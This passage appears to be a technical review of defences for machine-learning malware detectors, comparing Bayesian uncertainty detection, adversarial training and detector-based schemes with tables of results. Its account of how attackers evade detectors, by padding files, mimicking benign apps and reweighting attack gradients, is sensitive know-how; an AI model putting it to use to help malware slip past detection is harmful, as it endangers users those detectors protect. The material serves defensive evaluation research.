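Here f\* is the best classifier for ordinary data, f′ is the best one after retraining on the attacks, and E and E_a are the error rates without and with the attack. If an attack raises the error from 2% to 60% and retraining lowers it to 10%, the features account for 8 points of the increase and the learning algorithm for 50. The 8 points come from malware that has the same feature values as benign software. An uncertainty score can't separate the two either, since identical feature vectors get identical scores.

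*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) therefore looks for a solution in the feature mapping. An attacker can change almost any static feature by padding the program with useless sections or system calls. A monotonic detector, whose malware score never falls as features are added, would be immune to padding. The paper proves that any robust detector can be written as a monotonic detector on some hidden set of features. It is hard to find such features that are also informative, and Li, Cui and colleagues say that monotonic classifiers tend to lose notable accuracy.

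### Bayesian adversarial training in feature space

A year before the uncertainty paper, the same group combined adversarial training with SVGD. *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* trains on altered feature vectors rather than altered files, and justifies this with a version of the argument by Pierazzi and colleagues. The argument is that a working malware file evades the detector only if its vector does, so the vectors of working adversarial files are a subset of all adversarial vectors. A detector that is robust to all adversarial vectors is therefore also robust to those files.

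The proof assumes that the limits on vectors are at least as loose as the limits on files. In the experiments, the limit on vectors caps how much any single feature can change. Real files have no such cap, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes a feature by more than the cap.

The method, Adv-MalBayes, replaces the training data in Bayes' rule with attacked data:

p(θ | D_adv) = p(θ) × ∏ p(y | x_adv, θ) / Z.

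SVGD approximates this posterior as before, but with the loss computed on attacked vectors. The attack uses projected gradient descent, and each step follows the sign of the networks' average loss gradient.

That average can be a poor guide for the attack. For malware, the gradient of one network's loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the network's malware probability. A network that is already fooled, with p = 0.01, gets a weight of 0.99, while one that still resists, with p = 0.9, gets only 0.1. If the attacker instead uses the loss of the averaged prediction, the weights are proportional to p(1 − p), and the resisting network gets about nine times as much weight as the fooled one. Feng and colleagues made this change when they corrected earlier attacks on Bayesian networks, so the robustness figures for Adv-MalBayes may be too high.

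The paper also bounds the difference between the error rate on attacked files, R_adv, and on the originals, R:

|R_adv − R| ≤ 1 − E[ exp( E_θ Σ_c p(c | x, θ) log p(c | x_adv, θ) ) ].

The sum over the two labels c is minus the cross-entropy between a network's predictions for the original and the altered vector. The proof starts from the chance that labels drawn from the two predictions differ, then applies Jensen's inequality. If a network gives a file a malware probability of 0.95 before the attack, the bound is 0.19 when the attack lowers that probability to 0.90, and 0.89 when it lowers it to 0.10. The bound is small only where training has already made the network resist the attack. It also applies to a single network, so it doesn't explain why ten networks should do better than one.

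The researchers assumed that attacked and original data have similar distributions. A year later, they hypothesised that adversarial malware lies where training data are sparse. These ideas are easier to reconcile after adversarial training, which adds labelled examples to the sparse regions. But it also trains all the networks to classify attacked files as malicious, which removes the disagreement between them that an uncertainty detector needs.

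Both hardened detectors faced PGD attacks on two collections of Windows malware. The table gives the percentage of malware they still caught:

| Detector and data | No attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hardened network, SOREL-20M | 95.4 | 89.9 | 47.7 | 13.3 |
| Adv-MalBayes, SOREL-20M | 95.5 | 90.5 | 62.9 | 23.1 |
| One hardened network, EMBER | 86.9 | 79.5 | 64.0 | 42.8 |
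| Adv-MalBayes, EMBER | 89.2 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 52.6 |

Using several networks improves robustness by about 15 points at an attack budget of 0.1, but on SOREL-20M both detectors lose most of their robustness at larger budgets. In a test with a one-step attack, detection stayed above 92% at every budget, even where PGD reduced it to 31%, so testing with weak attacks overstates robustness here too.

The group also tested real programs. The attack added a section of 100,000 identical bytes to each of the 7,137 programs in the first set. The second set was the 1,001 programs by Erdemir and colleagues that the 2024 paper also used.

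| Detector | Padded programs caught | Greedy attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| Bayesian network | 72.5% | 83.1% |
| One hardened network | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Adv-MalBayes | 99.9% | 99.9% |

On real files, adversarial training helped more than averaging over networks. It added 17 to 23 points to a single network, while averaging without adversarial training added 3 to 8. Combining the two worked best. Both sets of files are transfer attacks.

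The second column shows that an ordinary network already labelled as malicious three quarters of the 1,001 programs used in the 2024 Windows test. If the 2024 detectors behaved similarly, most of the files they were supposed to flag had not evaded them.

### Is uncertainty detection free?

By "free", Doan and colleagues mean that a Bayesian network already contains the uncertainty estimate, and that using it doesn't reduce performance on ordinary files. Their results for unattacked Android apps are:

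| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 94.82% | 93.52% | 97.56% | 96.89% |
| One network | 94.52% | 93.12% | 97.21% | 96.42% |
| Dropout | 93.52% | 92.45% | 94.97% | 95.72% |
| SVGD | 93.45% | 91.68% | 96.23% | 95.48% |
| Variational inference | 93.37% | 91.76% | 95.47% | 95.18% |

(This AUC measures how well the detector separates malware from benign apps, not how well it flags attacks.)

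SVGD scores about a percentage point lower than a single network on every measure. If recall is the share of malware caught, SVGD misses 8.3% of malware, about a fifth more than the 6.9% the single network misses. The loss could be larger, because the reported recall may be an average over malware and benign apps. That could explain why the F1 values are all slightly below the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If recall is averaged this way and recall on benign apps stayed the same, recall on malware fell by nearly 3 points.

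The ensemble is slightly more accurate than a single network, but its AUC against PGD fell to 54% at the largest attack budget. Only SVGD, which does lose some accuracy, kept a high AUC.

A difference of one point could be due to chance, because the results don't include a range over training runs. The direction of the difference also varies with the data. In the 2023 Windows tests, Bayesian networks beat single ones by up to 20 points at low false-alarm rates. The 2024 experiments also include no adversarially trained detector, which matters more for the comparison. Li, Cui and colleagues report that their hardened detector lost less than 2.16% accuracy on ordinary files. That loss is not clearly worse than SVGD's, because the datasets and measures differ.

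**Training time** can be measured roughly in gradient passes. In each pass, a batch goes forward through one network and the gradient comes back. An ordinary network needs one pass per update. The counts below assume networks of equal size, the same number of updates, and ten attack steps wherever adversarial training is used. They also assume that a gradient for the features takes as long to compute as one for the weights, and they ignore small extras such as computing the distances between particles in SVGD.

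| Detector | Gradient passes per update | Network passes per file in use |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout or variational inference | 1 | 10 |
| Ensemble or SVGD, ten networks | 10 | 10 |
| One hardened network, every file attacked | 11 | 1 |
| One hardened network, only malware attacked | about 2 | 1 |
| Adv-MalBayes, ten networks | 110 | 10 |

The objective above attacks only malware, which makes up about 10% of the Android data. The ten attack steps therefore take about as much computation as one ordinary pass, and SVGD takes five times as much as adversarial training. If the trainer attacked every file, hardening one network would take about as much computation as training ten ordinary ones. Including the unaltered files in the loss as well would add a twelfth pass.

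Training several networks may still take less wall-clock time than adversarial training. A defender with ten processors can train the ten members of an ensemble at once, but the attack steps in adversarial training have to run one after another. Adversarial training may also need more updates, which this count leaves out.

Running ten passes per file matters less, because the passes take little time compared with extracting the file's features. In the 2023 paper, extracting a Windows file's features took 160 milliseconds on average. Ten passes through a network with a million weights need about ten million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in roughly 10 milliseconds. Storing ten networks takes ten times the memory of storing one, but these networks are small.

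SVGD most clearly reduces engineering work, because defenders don't have to write an attack, choose its budget or worry that it produces impossible files. But they have to set an alarm threshold and deal with the flagged files, which a hardened classifier doesn't require.

### Training a model to recognise attacks

A middle approach between the two is to train a detector to give altered inputs high uncertainty. *LiBRe* (2021) observes that a Bayesian network's uncertainty about adversarial examples is not always reliable unless the network is designed for detection. It therefore trains the model to be uncertain about randomly perturbed inputs. Random noise requires no attack steps, so this adds little computation to training. *LiBRe* reports better detection than earlier methods on image classification, face recognition and object detection.

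It is less clear what a malware detector would learn from random noise. If an app's vector has 545,000 coordinates, thirty strings picked at random will mostly be rare, while an attacker would choose strings that make the app look benign. Adding strings from benign apps might work better, but an attacker could still avoid resembling noise by adding whole groups of strings that normally occur together.

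PAD also uses noise, but combines it with adversarial training. It adds a second network that learns to separate ordinary vectors from ones in which at least half the features have been set to their maximum. If this adversary detector's score ψ is above a threshold, a file that the malware detector calls benign gets the answer "not sure", much like a flag for high mutual information. Training then attacks both networks at once by maximising

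F(θ, x′, 1) − λψ(x′).

The first part of the expression rewards fooling the malware detector, and the second penalises a suspicious score. ψ is strongly convex by design, so for large enough λ the whole expression is concave and has only one peak, which gradient steps can find. This gives PAD a theoretical guarantee that ordinary adversarial training lacks, but the guarantee no longer applies if an attacker chooses a smaller λ, which they are free to do.

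Li, Cui and colleagues tested PAD with 18 adaptive attacks as well as attacks that ignore the second network. On the Drebin data, accuracy stayed above 81% under 30 attacks. The exception was mimicry guided by several benign apps (30 on Drebin), which fits the earlier argument that imitation is the hardest case. In the later test of PAD described earlier, 90% of attacks succeeded with up to fifty changes.

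PAD also raises false alarms. The paper gives the example of a threshold that accepts 95% of the training files. With that threshold, the company that scans 100,000 benign files a day would get up to 5,000 "not sure" answers.

### Why cheap detection would be surprising

It seems easier to notice that a file is suspicious than to label it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is small. Suppose a detector labels an unaltered input x correctly without rejecting it, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within a distance ε of x. One can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

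1. Run the detector on the altered input x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and use the label of that input.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers.

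He used this result to check 14 published detectors of adversarial images. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier much more robust than any known. One detector's figures implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. The main reason was that most of the evaluations used no adaptive attacks.

The argument is even simpler for malware because only malicious files are under attack, so the defender can label every flagged file malicious. This turns a detector that withstands changes of size ε into a classifier that withstands the same changes, without a search or halving ε. Benign files that the detector flags are mislabeled as malware. Robust detection of adversarial malware is therefore exactly as hard as robust classification at the same false-alarm rate.

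This gives a way to judge SVGD's AUC of 97.9% against PGD with 90 changed features. Tramèr notes that a single AUC gives no useful bound, so we have to assume how the scores are distributed. If the scores of benign and attacked apps follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that flags 7.6% of benign apps would catch 92.4% of attacked ones. If that held against every attack, labelling flagged apps malicious would stop at least 92% of attacks with 90 changes. The best adversarially trained system in *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* stopped about 35% of attacks with up to 50 changes. The tests differ in data and false-alarm rates, but the gap is large enough to suggest that SVGD is either a breakthrough in robust classification or vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried on it.

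Testing an attack on feature vectors would take little computation. Attacking 1,000 malicious apps, with 100 steps per app and ten networks, would require a million gradient computations, each for a single app. That is fewer than the roughly 1.5 million needed to train the ten networks for one pass through the 152,000 apps.
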